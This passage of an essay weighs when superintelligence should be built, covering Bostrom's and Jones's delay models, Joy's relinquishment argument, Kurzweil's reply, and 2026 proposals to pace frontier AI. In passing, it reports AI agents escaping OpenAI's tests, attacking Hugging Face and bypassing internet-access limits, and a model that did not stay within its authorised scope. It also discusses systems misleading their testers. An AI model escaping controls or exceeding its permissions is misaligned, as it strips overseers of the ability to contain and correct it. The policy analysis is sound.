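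He drew the opposite conclusion, that safety should almost always come before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A ten-year delay loses only a hundred-millionth of a future that lasts a billion years, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Jones's model gives future people more weight when the discount rate is lower. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls, which is consistent with Bostrom's view. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91 per cent in one of Jones's examples with a risk aversion of 2. The birth rate stays the same in that example, so fewer deaths mean a larger population in every later generation, and all of those people also live longer.

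The 91 per cent figure assumes that society must either use AI now or never use it, so a society that refuses AI gives up longer lives permanently. If it could have them a century later at a much lower risk, future generations would keep almost all of the benefit, and there would be no case for accepting a 91 per cent risk. Jones says that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be reduced, and that his calculations apply once it can't.

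He also points out that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a random 10 per cent of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, because it leaves nobody to rebuild, so they would accept less risk than his model justifies.

### The people who would die waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He therefore argues that developing superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with a fatal heart condition than like Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason.

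In his simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

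The 97 per cent figure assumes that people value a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, one of the rates that Bostrom uses, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years of present life and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The limit then falls to 44 per cent, which is still very high but less than half the original figure.

The conclusion is less of a reversal than it seems. *Astronomical Waste* already argued that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed, because those people need to live long enough to benefit. The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they count different people. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves possible future generations for later work and doesn't claim that the view he analyses is correct.

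### Whether waiting makes AI safer

The surgeon might be better next year. Bostrom therefore adds safety research that reduces the risk of a launch by a fixed proportion each year, and asks how long people should wait. This table covers the version without discounting:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 2.6 years |
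| 50% | launch now | wait 9.4 years | wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | wait 14 years | wait 14 years | wait 4.6 years |
| Risk below which waiting no longer helps | 69% | 19% | 3% |

The bottom row follows from his formula, and the other rows are his own results. Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does too because the safety work is soon finished. The longest delays usually come at intermediate rates of progress.

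Some of the results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch now. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, it is to wait 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, it is to launch now again, and if extra years of life lose a little of their value as they accumulate, it is to wait 4.4 years. Bostrom says that such changes in assumptions don't overturn the general pattern. That is true of many of the cases he considers, but the changes make a large difference in this one.

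The basic model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people are young enough to have a low risk of dying. If safety research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, using 0.75 per cent in Jones's formula makes waiting worthwhile until the risk is down to about 6 per cent, instead of 19 per cent. The people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, so for a delay of a decade or two the right death rate is probably between 0.75 and 2.5 per cent.

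Earlier work on timing treated extinction from other causes as the risk of waiting. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a successful launch rises proportionally faster than the other dangers accumulate. If those dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, and a launch has a 90 per cent chance of success, another year is worth it if safety research adds more than 0.09 percentage points to that chance. With Bostrom's 2.5 per cent death rate, the year would have to add more than two points. Binder still found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish developers would accept higher risks, so sharing safety techniques with them might encourage them to launch sooner.

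Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* and also considers pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had affected the results on pausing, and that the corrected version recommended a pause in some cases. The error shows that these models are hard to check by intuition, even for the people who build them.

The timing of a pause may matter more than its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they put it to full use, because they can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. He thinks progress would be very rapid for the first weeks or months, fairly rapid for the next year or so, and slower after that. In this version, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months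 or a few years.

That advice depends on people keeping control of the system while they study it, and being willing to stop when the commercial and military rewards are greatest. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July 2026 did so before any launch, while they were supposed to be under study. If a system can escape or mislead its testers, much of the danger comes before the pause, and reaching that stage quickly leaves less time to prepare.

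Bostrom also warns that a pause could come too early and make people less willing to pause again, move the work to secret military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. He prefers that a leading developer pause by using up its own lead, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that leads are now only a few months long, which might not be enough time.

### Whose preferences decide

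*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong objections. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, commented on the LessWrong copy that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he was studying one part of a more complicated moral view. He agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but said that concern for elderly parents favours speed.

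Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have bet everything on a tiny chance of immortality. A 3 per cent chance of success would have been enough under the 97 per cent rule, and if any generation had taken that bet, we would almost certainly not be here. Bostrom notes that the risk could also stand for the share of people who die at launch. The rule would then justify killing 96 per cent of humanity for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which most people would reject. These are good reasons not to use life expectancy as the only test, though they don't show that the lives lost to delay should be ignored.

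Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for going faster. In *Import AI 445*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) headed a summary of the paper with the claim that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". He added that slowing down might make sense at the very end. The paper says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

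In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Consent matters more because people's interests conflict. In Jones's model, poorer people have more to gain from taking the risk, and Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed. But an 80-year-old may prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild, and a poor person may doubt that the benefits would reach them, so neither model can replace asking them.

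## Proposals to hold back, from Bill Joy in 2000 to the AI companies in 2026

People unwilling to take the risk still need a way to hold the technology back, and Vinge thought competition made that impossible. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, disagreed. In 2000 he pointed out that the United States had already given up one dangerous technology, biological weapons, and he wanted people to give up others before it was too late. Kurzweil's reply contains most of the objections that people now raise against slowing AI.

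### Joy's case for relinquishment

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his worry to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication. Joy came to accept that computers powerful enough for human-level machines could exist by about 2030, but he was sure Kurzweil was understating the danger. Joy was most troubled by a passage about how people might let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until switching them off would amount to suicide. He then found that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but thought the argument deserved an answer.

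Joy's own argument covers genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms). All three could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but something that doubled in number every hour would grow from one to about 17 million in a day. These technologies could also let individuals cause mass harm. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and secret information, but Joy expected that knowledge alone would eventually be enough to make something as destructive, without large facilities. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, so they had little reason to publicise the dangers.

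Joy considered and rejected two other responses. Settling other planets would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Eric Drexler had proposed a shield that would act as an immune system for the biosphere and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a system could attack the biosphere itself, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. The remaining option was relinquishment, which means giving up the development of a technology because it is too dangerous. Joy accepted that this would require limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

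Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but others could then have copied them easily, so the United States was safer without them. An international treaty followed in 1972. This is a weaker precedent than Joy suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. The treaty had no inspection system that might have exposed the expansion.

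Joy knew that verification would be difficult, and that it gets harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a permitted one. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, whereas a laboratory designing a dangerous virus may look much like one designing a vaccine. He therefore wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets, and a code of ethics requiring scientists to report violations. He admitted that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy.

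Some of Joy's technical expectations were wrong. He thought the key breakthrough for assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost any product from individual molecules, was quite likely within 20 years, but it still hasn't happened. He also thought software that copied itself across a network was mostly a nuisance that would at worst disable a machine or the network. Many AI developers now worry much more about this kind of replication than about assemblers.

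### Kurzweil's reply

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real but objected to giving up whole fields of research. He argued that this would mean telling millions of people with cancer that researchers were cancelling their treatments because someone might misuse the same methods. He also argued that it would be "economic suicide" for any company or country that did it alone.

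He doubted that anyone could separate the dangerous fields from the rest. Nanotechnology, for example, comes from many unconnected projects throughout industry that are making components smaller for different reasons. Stopping it would mean stopping much of modern engineering. In The Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, he concludes that only a totalitarian system could enforce such a ban.

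Even then, he expected the work to continue underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have all the expertise. The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle goes further in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, arguing that a ban that is 99.99 per cent effective is not effective at all, because the remaining 0.01 per cent will carry on. He is right if one person can build the weapon, since a single violation then defeats the ban. But if building it takes thousands of engineers and an expensive factory, a ban that stops nearly all of them probably stops the weapon too.

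Kurzweil also argued that bans weaken defence, because the people who develop vaccines need much the same knowledge as the people who design viruses. He told Congress in 2003 that antiviral drugs should have a much higher priority (*Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*). He pointed out that a bioterrorist, unlike a drug company, doesn't need a regulator's approval. The point about defence is probably his best argument, at least for biology, because people would need protection from those who broke the ban.

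His example of a successful defence is less convincing. He estimated that the damage from computer viruses was much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks, because programmers could study the viruses and respond. He expected the objection that computer viruses don't usually kill anyone, and replied that people would respond far more intensely to a threat that did. But programmers learned to fight viruses by recovering from many attacks, and nobody can count on recovering from an attack that kills a large part of the population.

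Kurzweil supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would forbid a few specific designs and leave the rest of the field alone. One guideline would forbid machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another idea, Merkle's "broadcast architecture", would let machines copy themselves only with instructions from a secure central server, so that people could stop the copying. According to an archived letter in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, Kurzweil thought that narrow limits would not solve the problem but would give people more time to develop defences.

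The two men therefore disagreed mainly about how much to give up. Kurzweil's alternative would also limit freedom, since it included regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance. It would probably be less oppressive than a ban on whole fields, but would rely on some of the same powers.

### What the proposals of 2026 would slow

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among other companies. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their reason was that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody can currently slow all of them together.

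Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is close to Joy's fear of runaway replication, but Joy considered replication on computer networks a nuisance.

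Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as regulators place supervisors inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

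He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about how dangerous systems behave. Today's models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is plausible and resembles Bostrom's case for pausing late, but it also suits Anthropic, because it implies the company was right to keep building until now.

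*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the details. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. They could also stop any model that passed a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this rule to a cap on compute but proposes no specific levels, so nobody can yet say how much it would slow AI development.

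Chan and colleagues set three priorities for governments. The first is to find out what is happening, so they want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their software is becoming more efficient, and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. The disputed estimates of r lack these figures. Companies would also report incidents involving AI systems used only internally, and governments could place auditors inside the companies.

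Their next priority is to develop ways to control an intelligence explosion. These include limits on how fast capabilities may rise, tools for checking that countries keep an agreement, and procedures for pausing particular research jobs in a data centre. The last priority is to prepare for the effects, for example by writing emergency plans, investing in medical defences and setting legal limits on how governments use AI. Chan and colleagues want all this ready in advance because ordinary policymaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion began.

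Larsen and Dean (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project, propose a more specific plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. AI companies would disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. The companies would then shift compute from making AI more capable to serving customers and studying safety. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, so a cap of 15 per cent would cut that by more than three quarters. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

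| Proposal | What would slow down | Who would act | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Automated AI research, if it became necessary | The US government and other countries | With tools that still need developing |
| Amodei | Models whose capability outruns their safety, and the use of new models to build successors | A US regulator, then other governments | Evaluators inside companies, and compulsory tests |
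| Chan and colleagues | Rapid expansion of automated AI research | Governments | Compulsory reports, auditors and oversight of data centres |
| Larsen and Dean | Compute for making AI more capable | AI companies | Audited figures on the use of compute |

Support for these proposals is less independent than the number of names suggests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter and is a co-author of the paper by Chan and colleagues, as are two people from Anthropic. Still, they work for companies that would have to slow down, so self-interest alone doesn't easily explain their support.

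### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's most original proposal is to make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next one. The company could still use the model for safety work, and a regulator could extend the wait. The delay would give people time to study each model before it was used to develop the next one.

If training takes three months and each model starts work on its successor as soon as it is ready, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen each generation to five or six months. The wait would also set a minimum length for each generation, however fast training became. This matters because an explosion in Ord's strict sense requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero.

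A company could get around the limit in at least two ways. It could make a series of small improvements, each of which falls short of "much more capable". It could also keep using the previous model for research during the wait, and that model may already be very good at research. The rule would therefore slow the loop without stopping it. A regulator would also need a reliable measure of capability to apply the rule.

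According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to track progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. The measure takes little compute and is hard to saturate, but it covers only the first stage of training. Much of what makes an AI agent capable comes from later training and from the tools it uses, and a company could improve both without changing the perplexity of its base model.

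### What the companies and the White House have done

OpenAI has paused work several times since the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company took a two-week break in August from training its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company then stopped the affected run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools.

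OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. But by late November the company had released the next version, Astra 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

Anthropic's delay is different because the company says no incident caused it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January to improve the next model's security and alignment. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. It is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period, which would lengthen a three-month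 generation by only about 15 per cent.

The delay may still be costly. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had gone public, after raising $81.3 billion, only 11 days before Amodei announced the delay. A few hours later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

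The main government measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as a commitment to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

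| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Over |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, and OpenAI has released version 6.2 |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Delayed until January, or later if safety work falls behind |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | On trial |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Working at Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to some form of access |
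| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary |
| Amodei's legal speed limit | A proposal |

The companies have shown that they can stop for a few weeks, even at some commercial cost. But they chose when to stop and when to start again, and nobody outside the companies could have stopped them from continuing.

### The case against slowing down

Trump signed the accord but opposed any general slowdown. The Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports his promise not to stifle the technology. A few days earlier, he had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". People who take this position usually argue that a country that slows down will lose its lead.

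Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, raised a different objection, suggesting that the industry doesn't need to slow down together. He mentioned that Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If each company holds back its own unsafe models, a common limit might only delay the safe ones. Several companies held models back in 2026, which supports his view. But careful release decisions can't prevent harm from models that escape before release, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

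A company that holds back alone also risks falling behind competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This is a mild version of Merkle's argument that caution leaves the work to less cautious people. It counts against relying on voluntary delays but supports a rule covering every leading company, which Amodei wants.

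### Do Kurzweil's objections apply to AI?

The proposals of 2026 are closer to Kurzweil's narrow limits than to Joy's relinquishment. Amodei's waiting period resembles the broadcast architecture because both let development continue but give people a chance to interrupt copying or self-improvement. Kurzweil's first objection, that bans forgo benefits, is therefore weaker against these proposals. People would still die during a delay if AI would have saved them, but society would get the benefits later.

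His objection about enforcement is also weaker for the most advanced AI, because governments can find huge data centres much more easily than they can find every laboratory able to alter a virus. They could supervise a few companies without monitoring the whole population.

But finding a data centre doesn't show what its chips are used for. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, study safety or train a more dangerous model, and by Joy's rule that makes checking difficult. So Larsen and Dean want auditors to verify how companies use their compute. Such audits would intrude on a few companies but would hardly affect anyone else's privacy.

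Kurzweil's warning about work going underground applies more strongly to open models that have already been published. Anyone can copy them, run them and remove their safeguards, and no government can recall them. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A limit that covered only closed models could therefore lose much of its effect within months, though open models would probably advance more slowly if their developers had fewer new methods to copy.

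A slowdown could give safety research and defence more years, but it couldn't keep the same capabilities out of reach permanently, because the compute needed to reach them keeps falling. If it falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. Governments can monitor clusters of 100,000 chips, but clusters of 1,200 would be far more numerous and easier to hide.

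The objection about defence applies to some delays more than others. The waiting period has an exception for safety work, so researchers could use the newest models to improve safeguards straight away. A delay in releasing models would keep them from attackers, but also from hospitals, banks and software companies that could use them to find their own weaknesses. One compromise is to give trusted defenders early access, although someone would have to decide which defenders to trust.

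### Rivalry with China

Rivalry between countries is harder to manage than competition between companies, because no regulator has authority over both the United States and China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones. Larsen and Dean's cap would delay American companies by about a year, which seems more than enough to lose the lead.

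ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies benefit from following American ones closely. They can train on the output of American models, copy methods that already work and avoid expensive mistakes. Without these advantages, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, the Chinese ones would have less to copy and would slow down too. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on compute to shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

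Another reason is that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If a year's progress requires four times the compute, a company that gave up half of its compute would fall only six months behind. But six months is almost the whole estimated lead over Chinese companies, so the argument depends heavily on them slowing down as well. Outsiders can only guess how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from copying, and the theft of one advanced model could erase the lead at once.

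Export controls on chips could provide more room to hold back. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and credits the controls with preserving democracies' advantage. Anthropic also benefits when Chinese competitors can't buy chips, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. But the controls could make an agreement with China harder to reach, because China would have to accept limits on its research while the United States was restricting China's chip supply.

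People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether a slowdown can work without China. Amodei calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead could last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research only as fast as needed to keep the lead.

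The disagreement depends mostly on how long safety research will take. The United States might manage most of a delay of a year or two alone, but a decade would require an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This criticism seems fair, because an estimate of one or two years needs much better evidence than anyone has published.

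### Who would control the brakes?

A government could abuse the power to stop AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let it slow every company except one it favours. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a similar criticism of Amodei's plan in the article on Freedom Bunker. He argues that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but doesn't address who would control its regulators, and that large companies could use complicated rules to keep out smaller ones.

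Amodei's plan reduces some of these risks. It applies only to companies at or near the frontier, lets states pass laws stricter than federal ones, and leaves companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. None of this would stop an administration from approving its allies' models and blocking their rivals'. Published criteria, appeals to a court and a regulator independent of the president would help, though each could also delay an urgent decision.

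Secrecy makes such abuse harder to detect. If a regulator relied on the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, the public would struggle to tell whether the regulator had blocked a model because it was dangerous or because it belonged to a competitor.
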